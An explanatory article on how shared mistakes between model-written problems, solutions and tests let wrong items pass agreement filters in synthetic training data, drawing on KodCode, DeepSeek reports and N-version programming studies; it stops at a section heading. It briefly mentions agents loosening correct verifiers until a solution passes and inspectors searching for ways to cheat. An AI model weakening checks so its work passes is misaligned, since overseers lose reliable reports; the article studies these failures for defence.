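# Correlated errors when one model family writes the problems, answers and tests

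## How models write and check their own training problems

Developers usually train a large language model in two stages. The model first learns to continue text, most of which people wrote. It then practises on problems, such as mathematics questions or programming exercises. A program marks each attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Writing good problems by hand is slow, so developers increasingly have language models write them. A set of these problems is a verifiable dataset if each problem comes with a program or a reference answer that can be used to mark an attempt right or wrong. The verifier is whatever does the marking, such as an answer key, a test suite or a checking program.

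Often one model, or several models from the same family, writes the problem, the answer and the tests. Models are in the same family if they share a developer, a base model or much of their training data. No team reads several hundred thousand items one by one, so the developer keeps an item when its parts agree. But parts written by the same model or family can agree because they contain the same mistake, and an item like that passes this check as easily as a correct one.

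### The steps of the pipeline

A developer shows a model a few existing exercises, a piece of code or a page of software documentation and asks for a new problem. The same model or a related one then solves it. A language model draws each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same request can yield a different answer each time, and the developer can sample many solutions to one problem.

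For programming problems, a model also writes unit tests. A unit test is a few lines of code that call the solution with one input and compare the result with an expected output, which is what a correct program must give for that input. For a function that adds two numbers, a test might call it with 2 and 3 and expect 5. A model works out the expected output from the same problem statement that the solver read. The developer then runs solutions against the tests and keeps the items where the results match the expected outputs.

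A mathematics problem often has only a final answer, with no code to run as a check. The usual substitute is self-consistency, which is agreement among several answers to the same problem sampled from one model. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced it as a way of answering questions, in which the model is prompted to write out several different lines of reasoning and the final answer that most of them reach is used. Dataset builders have since used it as a filter. In *SynCo* (2026), for instance, a model writes tasks with reference answers, and a consensus check drops any task whose answer has too little support among separate solutions.

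The survivors serve two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to reproduce the kept answers word by word, and the tests have done their work once the filtering is over. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a method that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced under that name, needs the problem and the verifier instead. The model writes its own answer *y* to a problem *x*, and a verification function *v* pays a reward if the answer passes. Training maximises the average of

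*v*(*x*, *y*) − β · KL[π(*y*|*x*) ‖ π_ref(*y*|*x*)]

where π is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed reference copy, KL measures how far the first has drifted from the second, and β sets the price of drifting. In the common variant GRPO, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, the model answers each problem several times and each reward counts relative to the group: subtract the group's mean, divide by its standard deviation. An answer that passes where its siblings fail gets a strong push.

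A bad test in fine-tuning therefore lets through a bad example, but in RLVR it grades every attempt at that problem for as long as the problem stays in training, and moves the model towards whatever passes.

### KodCode

*KodCode* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole procedure for building a public dataset of 447,000 Python problems, each with a solution and tests. The paper compares the dataset with human-written collections that each hold between 10,000 and 26,000 problems.

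Several models wrote the questions. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, wrote the simple ones by completing openings such as "Write a Python function". GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote new contest and interview questions in the style of human-written ones. Seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families wrote another subset. The rest were based on textbook algorithms, library documentation and older synthetic collections.

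GPT-4o wrote each solution and its tests in one reply, following a prompt for an answer and then for unit tests "to verify your answer". The solution was therefore already in its context when it wrote the tests. Xu and colleagues ran the tests and kept a question only if the solution passed and the tests reached 100% branch coverage, meaning that the tests together exercised both outcomes of every conditional in the solution.

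GPT-4o got up to ten attempts at each question, because dropping every question that failed would have left mostly easy ones. Each attempt produced a new solution and new tests, since a wrong test, if reused, would have made every later solution fail. Each new pair had to at least match the branch coverage of the earlier ones. Going from one attempt to five raised the average pass rate by over 20%, and going on to ten added another 4%. The researchers discarded questions that failed all ten attempts as probably flawed, which left 279,000 items. A model then rewrote questions as code-completion exercises, given their solutions and tests. This added 168,000 items but no new solutions or tests, so any error in the originals carries over to the rewritten copies.

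Repeated attempts keep more hard questions in a dataset, but they also give errors more chances to coincide. Suppose, for illustration, that one attempt at an easy question yields a correct matching pair 80% of the time and a wrong but matching pair 1% of the time, and that the figures for a hard question are 5% and 2%. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, a single attempt at each produces a dataset in which about 3% of items are wrong. If the builder instead allows up to ten attempts and stops at the first match, the dataset includes nearly all the easy questions and about half of the hard ones, and about 10% of its items are wrong. A match on any given question is as reliable as before, but the error rate rises because the dataset contains a larger share of hard questions, on which matches are more often wrong.

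Xu and colleagues checked their filter against tests written by people. They ran the pipeline on 90 questions from MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and 381 from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest-style problems. Of the 80 MBPP solutions that passed GPT-4o's own tests, 78 also passed the human-written ones, after a manual review that excused mismatches of input format and numerical precision. On LiveCodeBench, 189 of 190 did. These results are good, though two failures in 80 are compatible with a true error rate of almost 9%. A larger limitation is that people wrote these questions, whereas a model wrote the ones in KodCode, where the problem statement itself can be wrong. Xu and colleagues print a sample question about finding the longest palindromic subsequence of a string. Its stated answer for "abcd" is the empty string, although any single letter is a palindrome.

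The dataset still works as training material. For fine-tuning, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from a different developer, answered each question three times, and the researchers kept the answers that passed GPT-4o's tests. Training on 50,000 of these raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct's average score over five benchmarks from 59.3 to 61.2. RLVR on about 10,000 problems, with a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, raised the 7B version's score from 52.3 to 54.0. One would expect gains of this size from mostly correct data, but they are little help in estimating how much of it is wrong.

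Other researchers build on such a dataset. In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) took a tenth of KodCode, had GPT-4o-mini select 1,327 problems relevant to software security, and fine-tuned models on new reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for those problems. They left the problem statements unchanged.

### What laboratories do now

KodCode is from early 2025 and GPT-4o is far behind current models, but the method is still in use. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an agent (a model that acts through software tools over many steps) that builds whole practice environments. Given a category such as trip planning, the agent fills a database, writes tools for querying it, and proposes a task and two Python functions, one that solves the task and one that verifies a solution. If the solution fails verification, the agent modifies either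 function until the solution passes. It then makes the task harder and updates both functions. DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on the results and kept the tasks that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts, leaving 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

The repair step is weaker than KodCode's rule in one respect. KodCode's pipeline discarded both halves of a failed pair, but here the agent may edit either half, so it can end a disagreement by loosening a correct verifier instead of fixing a wrong solution. The later filter removes tasks that no attempt can pass, but it does not catch a verifier that is too lax. In DeepSeek's favour, the designers chose tasks that are hard to solve and easy to check. For example, finding a trip plan that meets a dozen conditions takes a search, but the conditions can be checked one at a time. These tasks were also only about 5% of the agent tasks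 in the report. The software-repair tasks came from real GitHub issues and the code changes that resolved them.

By September 2026 DeepSeek had divided the work of making coding problems among several agents. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a pipeline in which one agent designs the task and the points to evaluate, a second sets up the environment and test code, and several others attempt the task. An inspection agent then looks for factual errors, mismatches between description and evaluation, and ways to cheat, and a repair agent fixes what it finds. The report attributes essentially all of the gains in this stage of training to better synthesized data and environments, but calls the model's ability to construct tasks "far from perfect". If the agents are copies of one model, giving each a fresh start and different instructions should remove some slips, but not the habits they all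 acquired in training.

Other recent pipelines link the writing of tasks and tests more closely. In *Envs-FORGE* (2026), one model jointly rewrites the instruction, reference solution and tests, and an item enters training only if the solution passes the tests. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that takes random walks through the available tools, then works backwards from them to write a task instruction and a verification script. Teacher agents attempt the tasks, and the developers keep the attempts that pass the script's checks.

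*Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how many bugs can survive such checks. GPT-5 wrote 1,000 environments with 10,000 tasks and the code to verify them, and it also judged the attempts during training. When code failed to run, an automatic repair step gave GPT-5 the error message and had it try again. This step could detect only crashes, not code that ran but was wrong. When two other models inspected 100 of the finished environments, GPT-5.1 reported bugs in 74% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 83%. Manual inspection traced 44% of the bugs to unusual inputs that the code did not handle. Many of these bugs affect only rare uses, and agents trained in the environments improved on three outside benchmarks. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) calls the evaluation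 of correctness well established compared with that of diversity, complexity and fidelity, which seems generous given how many environments had reported bugs.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A verifier can fail in two directions. A false acceptance is a wrong answer or program that it passes. A false rejection is a correct one that it throws out, and the term also covers a sound problem that a filter discards, a loss large enough to need its own remedies. Gupta and Joshi write ρ⁺ for the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer and ρ⁻ for the probability that it rejects a correct one. A correct answer then earns the reward with probability 1 − ρ⁻ and a wong one with probability ρ⁺, so the average advantage of being correct is

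*J* = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

If a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, *J* (1 minus the two error rates) is 0.7, and the model still learns, but from a weaker signal. When *J* is 0, correct answers earn no more reward on average than wrong ones.

Whether a verifier more often accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones depends on the kind of verifier. Programs that compare a final mathematical answer with a key almost never accept a wrong one, but in one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, they accepted only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average, because they can treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. Test suites more often accept wrong programs, because no finite list of inputs covers every case. This pattern can reverse when language models write the tests. In another study they cover, tests that models wrote to close such gaps were defective 61.9% of the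 time and rejected the known correct program.

The formula for *J* assumes that errors occur at random among the correct answers and among the wrong ones. But shared errors come from a particular misreading, so every answer with that misreading passes and answers without it may fail.

Agreement is evidence of correctness because two parties who work separately seldom make the same mistake. Suppose a solver and a test writer each misread 10% of problems, each problem can be misread in only one way, and the tests always expose a difference in reading. If the misreadings are independent, both are right on 81% of problems, both are wrong on 1%, and they disagree on 18%. A filter that keeps only the problems where they agree leaves 1 wrong item in 82, or about 1.2%. If the test writer instead misreads exactly the problems that the solver misreads, the filter removes nothing and 10% of the dataset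 is wrong. If the test writer misreads half of the problems that the solver misreads, and still misreads 10% overall, 5.6% of the filtered dataset is wrong.

In general, the share of kept items that are wrong is *s*/(*s* + *r*), where *s* is the probability that the solver and the test writer make the same mistake and *r* is the probability that both are right. Neither the solver's accuracy nor the test writer's is enough on its own to determine *s*. A low rejection rate does not show that few kept items are wrong, because the worst case above has the lowest rejection rate. How often models fail together has to be measured, and Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judge models are worth only about two independent votes.

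Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show mathematically in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the observations available during RLVR are not, in general, enough to detect wrongly accepted answers. Their remedy requires audits, which provide information about correctness from outside the verifier.

### A problem with two readings

A hypothetical problem shows how an interpretation can pass the tests because the answer and the tests share it: "Given the start and end times of a list of meetings, return the largest number of meetings in progress at once." A model solves it by sorting all the start and end times into one sequence, then adding one to a count at each start and subtracting one at each end.

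```python
def most_at_once(meetings):
    events = []
    for start, end in meetings:
        events.append((start, 1))
        events.append((end, -1))
    events.sort()
    current = best = 0
    for time, change in events:
        current += change
        if current > best:
            best = current
    return best
```

The problem statement leaves open whether a meeting that ends at 10 overlaps one that starts at 10, but the program treats them as not overlapping. When times are equal, Python sorts −1 before 1, so ends (−1) come before starts (1). For one meeting from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11, the count runs 1, 0, 1, 0, and the answer is 1. If starts came first, the count would run 1, 2, 1, 0, and the answer would be 2.

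The same model now writes the tests, perhaps in the same reply. It reads the statement the same way, adds the case of the two back-to-back meetings, and gives 1 as the expected output, so the solution passes. Branch coverage doesn't reveal the problem, because the code handles ties in the sort order and not in a conditional. A single meeting from 9 to 11 is enough for full coverage. The count rises to 1, which beats the best so far, and then falls to 0, which does not. Sampling more solutions may not help either, because if nine in ten put ends before starts at ties, self-consistency will select the same reading.

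So the item enters the dataset as verified. If the problem should have counted meetings that touch at 10 as overlapping, the reference solution is wrong, and the verifier accepts every program that makes the same mistake and rejects every correct one. If the problem statement allows either reading, the verifier rejects good programs that chose the other one. If the model had written no test with touching meetings, both kinds of program would pass and nobody would notice the ambiguity.

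In one of the two MBPP failures that Xu and colleagues found, the task was to decide whether two lines are parallel, with each line given as a tuple of coefficients. GPT-4o assumed three coefficients per line, which the question did not state, and its solution passed the tests it had written. A human-written test with two coefficients per line exposed the assumption.

The trip-planning task printed in *DeepSeek-V3.2* also has an ambiguous boundary. Its rule for hotels that cost 500 to 800 yuan a night includes a cap on the price of the afternoon's attraction ticket. A milder rule, without the cap, covers hotels that cost 200 to 500 yuan. A hotel at exactly 500 yuan falls under both rules, and the verification function has to apply one or the other.

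## Measuring whether models fail on the same inputs

Software engineers studied how often separately written programs share mistakes long before anyone trained a language model. In N-version programming, several teams independently write the same program from one specification, all the versions run on every input, and the majority output counts as correct. Some engineers also saw that they could save work in testing by running two versions on many inputs and, wherever the outputs agreed, assuming they were correct instead of finding the right output by hand. A filter that keeps a problem when its answer and tests agree also treats agreement as evidence of correctness, so the research on when that reasoning fails applies to it almost unchanged.

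### Why separately written programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, supplied the basic theory. Take all the programs that people might write for a specification and draw one at random. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that it fails on input *x*. Now draw a second program separately. On any one fixed input the two draws are independent, so both programs fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

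P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The squared mean is the product of the two average failure rates, which is how often both programs would fail if failures were independent. The variance is added to this, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. So if some inputs are harder than others, even programs written in isolation fail together more often than independence predicts.

Suppose the probability of failure, θ, is 0.01 on 90% of inputs and 0.5 on the other 10%. The average failure rate is 0.059, so if failures were independent, both programs would fail on about 0.35% of inputs. The true figure is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.0251, or about 2.5%, which is seven times higher. About 85% of failures happen on the hard 10% of inputs, so when one program fails, the input is probably hard, and the other program fails with probability 0.43 instead of 0.059.

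Two programs that rarely fail can still fail together far more often than independence predicts, because the gap depends on how much the probability of failure varies across inputs. The review *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which all failures fall on 1% of inputs. A single program fails with probability 0.0058, and both programs in a pair fail together with probability 0.0037, 110 times what independence predicts.

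Eckhardt and Lee did the same calculation for majority votes. With one distribution of θ that they thought realistic, and an average failure rate of 0.0002, a vote among five versions cut the failure rate about a hundredfold, while the independence formula predicts a cut of more than a hundred-thousandfold. On inputs where θ is above 0.5, adding versions makes the majority more likely to fail. Adding samples from a language model has the same effect on a problem that the model usually gets wrong, provided that the wrong samples give the same answer.

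Littlewood and colleagues thought θ(*x*) practically impossible to estimate because that would take many separately written programs for the same task, but a language model can easily write a hundred. However, the formula assumes separate draws. When one reply contains both the solution and the tests, as in KodCode, mistakes can also pass directly from one to the other.

### Drawing from two populations

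Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions that come from two different ways of working. Each has its own failure probability for each input, θ_A and θ_B, and

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative and the two fail together less often than independent programs would. This is the theoretical case for taking the solution from one model family and the tests from another.

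Suppose family B, like family A in the example above, fails half the time on some tenth of the inputs and 1% of the time on the rest. The right-hand column of the table shows the share of items kept by the filter that are wrong, pessimistically assuming that two wrong answers always match.

| Solver and test writer | Both fail | Wrong items among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.0035 | 0.4% |
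| Same family | 0.0251 | 2.7% |
| Two families that share half of their hard inputs | 0.0131 | 1.4% |
| Two families with no hard inputs in common | 0.0011 | 0.1% |

For a single family, the error rate on the hard tenth of items is much higher than the overall 2.7%. Both parts are right on a quarter of these items and both are wrong on another quarter, so half of the hard items that pass are wrong.

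By the same algebra, a mixed pair never fails together more often than the average of the two unmixed pairs, A with A and B with B, but it can fail together more often than the better of them. If A fails on 1% of attempts at every input and B fails on 50%, A and B fail together 0.5% of the time, while two draws from A fail together 0.01% of the time. Pairing a strong family with a much weaker one therefore helps little, even if their mistakes are very different.

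### Students and coding agents on the same task

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the independence assumption with 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each wrote a program that reads simulated radar points, checks fifteen mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Every student got a different set of tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all the programs. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off, in which testing makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse.

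The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a well-tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures were independent, the expected number would be about 126, which is 100.5 standard deviations lower. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. In a preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared in programs from both universities.

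Many engineers took the result as a reason to avoid N-version programming. But Littlewood and colleagues point out that groups of three programs voting by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups did worse than some individual programs.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment forty years later, with the same specification and number of tests. Five agent systems, including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, ran 23 models and wrote programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed the screening, and 27 of those programs never failed on the million inputs. There were 429 inputs on which two or more programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

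Ron and colleagues also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and let each group vote. Average failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 11,844 groups never failed. The published totals exactly fit a pattern in which 18 programs fail on the same 419 inputs and two others share a further 10 failures. In this pattern, the 31% of groups that contain at least two of the 18 fail on all 419 inputs. Voting removed nearly all other failures, including about 10,000 that only the worst program had. It reduced failures on the 419 inputs because only a minority of the programs failed on them. If 30 of the 48 had, voting in threes would have made those failures more common.

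One poor program in a pool can make the rest look more independent than they are. About 85 of the 115 expected joint failures come from pairing the worst program, which failed 10,469 times, with the others. Among the 13 Pascal programs, we would expect fewer than 3 joint failures if failures were independent, but there were 419.

Programs from different agent systems, which in most cases also used models from different developers, were modestly less likely to fail on exactly the same inputs. Among pairs in which both programs failed somewhere, 34 of 52 pairs from the same system (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 pairs from different systems (55%). These figures come from one program of unusual design and one attempt per configuration, so they are weak evidence of the typical size of the effect.

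### A score for two programs, and twelve models

A wider comparison needs a score that works for any two programs. Suppose a suite has *T* tests, program *i* fails *F_i* of them and program *j* fails *F_j*. If each program's failures fell at random among the tests, the expected number of shared failures would be

*E* = *F_i* *F_j* / *T*,

with variance

*V* = *F_i* *F_j* (*T* − *F_i*)(*T* − *F_j*) / (*T*² (*T* − 1)).

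If the programs share *O* failures, the score *z* = (*O* − *E*)/√*V* is the number of standard deviations by which the overlap exceeds chance. The score accounts for bad programs sharing many failures by accident.

With 100 tests and 10 failures for each program, *E* is 1 and *V* is 0.82. If the programs share 6 failures, *z* is about 5.5. The normal approximation is inaccurate for counts this small. It puts the probability of this much overlap below 1 in 50 million, whereas the exact (hypergeometric) probability of 6 or more shared failures is about 1 in 31,000. The exact value is the one to report, and a statistics library can compute it in one line.

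The formula treats all tests as equally hard, so unequal difficulty inflates *z*. Suppose 20 of the 100 tests are hard and all of both programs' failures are among those 20. Within the hard tests, the expected overlap is 10 × 10/20 = 5, and 6 shared failures give a *z* of only 0.9. One remedy is to sort tests into bands of difficulty and compute the expected overlap within each band. The difficulty ratings should come from unrelated programs, preferably human-written ones. If they come from the family under study, tests that the whole family fails because of a shared mistake will be rated as hard, and the correction will remove the correlation it is supposed to help measure.

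Correcting for difficulty is appropriate when the goal is to find out whether two models share a tendency. An estimate of how many wrong items will pass a filter should leave the effect of difficulty in, because a wrong item does the same damage whether the two models' errors coincide because of shared training or because the problem is hard for everyone.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) applied this score to twelve models on 224 contest-style problems, in five programming languages and with three prompt styles. A language model wrote scripts to generate the test inputs, but the expected outputs came from human-written reference solutions, so a model's misreading of a problem could not affect both its program and the expected outputs. The researchers excluded programs that failed three basic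 tests, as a real N-version project would.

On ordinary inputs, the average *z* was 2.04, and about 66% of pairs of programs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, the average rose to 3.39. Nogueira and colleagues scored the two kinds of input separately to limit the effect of unequal difficulty, though difficulty still varies within each kind. Pairs from the same model scored 0.36 higher than pairs from different models on ordinary inputs and 0.78 higher on edge cases. Prompt style made almost no difference, even with prompts for an unconventional solution.

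The researchers then had groups of three and five programs vote, and measured what fraction of the reliability gain they achieved compared with the gain expected if the programs failed independently. Across all groups, the fraction was 0.43 with three programs and 0.44 with five. The table compares groups whose programs all share the same model, language or prompt with groups that mix them.

| What the group has in common or mixes | Same, three programs | Mixed, three programs | Same, five programs | Mixed, five programs |
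|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Changing the model brings by far the largest benefit but still achieves less than half of the predicted gain. The choice of partner matters a great deal. The pair with the least overlap, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.59 of the gain with three programs and 0.69 with five. Voting raised average reliability only from 0.88 to 0.91, and no combination beat GPT-OSS alone, at 0.98. Someone with one clearly stronger model may do better using it for both roles than giving one role to a weaker model, as the algebra for A and B would suggest.

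The score can also miss shared causes of failure. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 partly correct programs by hand. On one problem, about how values connect on a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 patterns, but most had the same flaw. They worked from totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignored the layout. Two programs with the same flaw can fail on different tests and so get a low *z*.

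The twelve models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the rates will have changed. The programs in the missile experiment came from newer models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and their failures overlapped differently. Most of the programs had no failures, and most of the rest had the same failures.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

A wrong solution and a wrong test get past a filter together only if they give the same wrong output, so the rate at which both fail on the same input is an upper limit on *s*, the probability of a shared error. Researchers can count identical mistakes directly with multiple-choice questions, because every possible wrong answer is listed.

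*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a larger collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

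Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed a little more often. In the larger collection, a common developer added about 7 percentage points and a common architecture about 8, to a typical rate of about 40%. Most of the agreement therefore exists between models with no known connection. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Different brand names on a solver and a test writer therefore don't prove that they belong to different families.

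Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge, marking other models' answers against its own. Models weaker than the judge received inflated scores because the judge had made some of the same mistakes. Models from the judge's own company often had the most inflated scores. A model-written answer key in a training set causes wrong answers to be marked correct in the same way.

The chance figures assume that all wrong options are equally tempting, but some are nearly right or reflect a common slip. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores this. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested gave wrong answers to 160 ten-option questions. If the models had chosen at random among the wrong options, the most popular one would have drawn about 23% of them. The actual share varied across questions, spread fairly evenly from about 23% to 100%. When all 37 models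 choose the same option and it differs from the key, the key itself may be wrong. Open-ended mathematics and programming problems don't come with a list of tempting wrong answers, so these percentages cannot be applied to a pipeline that uses such problems.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built the correction for chance into the measure itself. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

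κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp)/(1 − *c*_exp).

Here *c*_obs is the observed agreement and *c*_exp is the expected agreement. For two models with accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂ on questions with *k* options, *c*_exp is *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)/(*k* − 1). If both models are right 80% of the time on ten-option questions, the expected agreement is 64.4%. If they actually agree on 75%, κ is 0.30. The full version uses the probabilities that the models give to each option, so it distinguishes a confident choice from a near tie.

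Goel and colleagues compared 130 models, each with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that better models make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same trend. Question difficulty does not seem to explain it, since similarity rose only slightly on harder questions. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code, where stronger models had more distinctive failures. These results do not strictly conflict, because one concerns which listed option a model chooses and the other concerns which tests a program fails, but they give no reliable rule for whether stronger models are better to pair with each other. For programming tasks, I would give more weight to the code experiment if its models were newer.

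A correlation between forecasting errors can mislead without a baseline. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models share the same outcomes, which can make their errors correlate. Forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had no training in common.

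If the errors of *N* voters have correlation ρ, the effective number of independent voters is *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ). *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) scored answers as right or wrong and found ρ of about 0.68 between runs of the same model. At that correlation, ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, so a developer who pays for extra samples gets very little independent evidence from them.

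### Measuring one's own pipeline

Published rates of shared failure depend on the models and tasks, so a dataset builder has to measure the pair of models the pipeline will use. A few hundred problems with trustworthy answers from outside the model family are enough for a first estimate. The problems should resemble the pipeline's own and be recent or private, because models may have memorized the answers to well-known ones.

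The solver answers each problem, and the test writer works out the expected outputs under the same conditions as in the real pipeline, so a test writer that normally sees the solution should see it here too. The builder then counts the problems on which both are right (*r*) and those on which both give the same wrong result (*s*), and computes *s*/(*s* + *r*). The builder has to record the outputs themselves, because marking each one only as right or wrong would not show whether two wrong outputs match.

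When the two roles work separately, repeated sampling gives a better estimate from the same problems. Suppose a model answers one problem ten times and gives six correct answers, three wrong answers of 12 and one wrong answer of 15. Two answers drawn from the ten without replacement are both wrong with probability (4 × 3)/(10 × 9) ≈ 0.13, and they are the same wrong answer with probability (3 × 2)/(10 × 9) ≈ 0.07. Averaging these probabilities over all problems estimates E[θ²] and *s*. Squaring the observed failure rate, 0.4² = 0.16, would overstate the probability that both are wrong, because it also pairs each answer with itself. For two families, the builder pairs every answer from A with every answer from B and counts the matches.

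The number of problems still limits the precision. If *s* is 1%, a sample of 300 contains about three problems' worth of shared errors, and extra answers to the other 297 add almost nothing. The comparison between pairings is often clearer than the absolute rate, because every pairing is tested on the same problems. Running A with A, B with B and A with B shows whether mixing is worth the extra effort. The comparison should also include a count of the problems the filter discards, since two families that disagree more will reject more good problems as well as more bad ones.

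When the parts are programs and tests, the pairwise *z* helps locate the overlap. The builder runs the solutions on inputs with trusted outputs, lists the pairs with the highest scores and reads a few of their common failures. A mistake that recurs across many problems, such as mishandling ties or empty lists, is a good target for a specific test. This measurement also shows which families to include when the builder gets expected outputs by voting across families.

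### Unclear problems and common training

Two models can fail on the same input because the problem statement is unclear, because the problem is hard for any model, or because both learned the same bad habit. The statistics look alike in all three cases, but the remedies differ. If the statement is unclear, a model from another family may well read it the same way, and then mixing families won't help. If it reads the statement differently, neither program is wrong, and the disagreement shows that a sentence in the statement needs rewriting. A differently trained family is especially likely to expose an error only when the cause is a learned habit.

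The missile programs contain examples of more than one kind. Most of the agents' shared failures came from two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points. When the points form an obtuse triangle, that circle is larger than necessary, and the smallest circle containing them has the longest side as its diameter. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors in their experiment to weaknesses in the specification, but this error looks to me like a plain mistake in geometry, since the condition has only one sensible meaning.

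Another failure comes from an ambiguity in the specification, which leaves open whether a program should compare the angle inside a corner or the angle around the outside. With exact arithmetic the choice makes no difference, but the task requires a comparison function with limited precision, so the two methods give different results in very close cases. Programs that ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro used a different method from the reference program and failed.

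Knight and Leveson found both kinds of angle error in the students' programs and blamed the students' mathematics. Four students compared cosines instead of angles, which also gives wrong results at limited precision. Others tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot 180. An earlier experiment had exposed the specification's ambiguities, and Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused the shared faults. People with varied education made the same errors, so shared training data need not explain every case of models failing together. Programs also failed together on the contest problems that Nogueira and colleagues used, although each problem had a single correct behaviour, which again suggests that ambiguity was not the cause.

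To test whether an unclear problem statement caused the shared error, one can clarify the statement and sample new programs. For the meetings problem, one version would add the sentence "A meeting that ends at 10 does not overlap one that starts at 10", and another would add the opposite rule. If nearly all the programs follow the rule in their version, the original wording caused the error. If many keep the old behaviour even when the statement rules it out, the error comes from the models. Running both versions through a second model family then shows whether the error is specific to the first, and a few solutions by competent human programmers show whether people make it too.

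## Filtering answers by agreement

Measuring shared failures requires problems with trusted answers. The new problems in a synthetic dataset have none, so the builder applies an agreement filter, which uses the model's own samples both to choose an answer for each problem and to decide which problems to keep.

### The rule and its formula

The solver answers a problem *n* times, each time from a fresh start. A program groups equal answers, and the answer in the largest group becomes the majority label, even if that group holds less than half of the samples. The problem stays in the dataset if the largest group has at least *m* members, where *m* out of *n* is the pass mark. The builder discards the other problems unless a later step recovers them.

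If each sample gives a certain answer with probability *p*, the chance that this answer reaches the pass mark is

*K*(*p*) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over *j* from *m* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* of the *n* samples. If *m* is more than half of *n*, two different answers can't both reach it, so a problem's chance of being kept is the sum of *K* over all its possible answers. With eight samples and a pass mark of six, an answer with *p* = 0.9 gets through with probability

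28 × 0.9⁶ × 0.1² + 8 × 0.9⁷ × 0.1 + 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.96.

The result is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

### A pool of 1,000 problems

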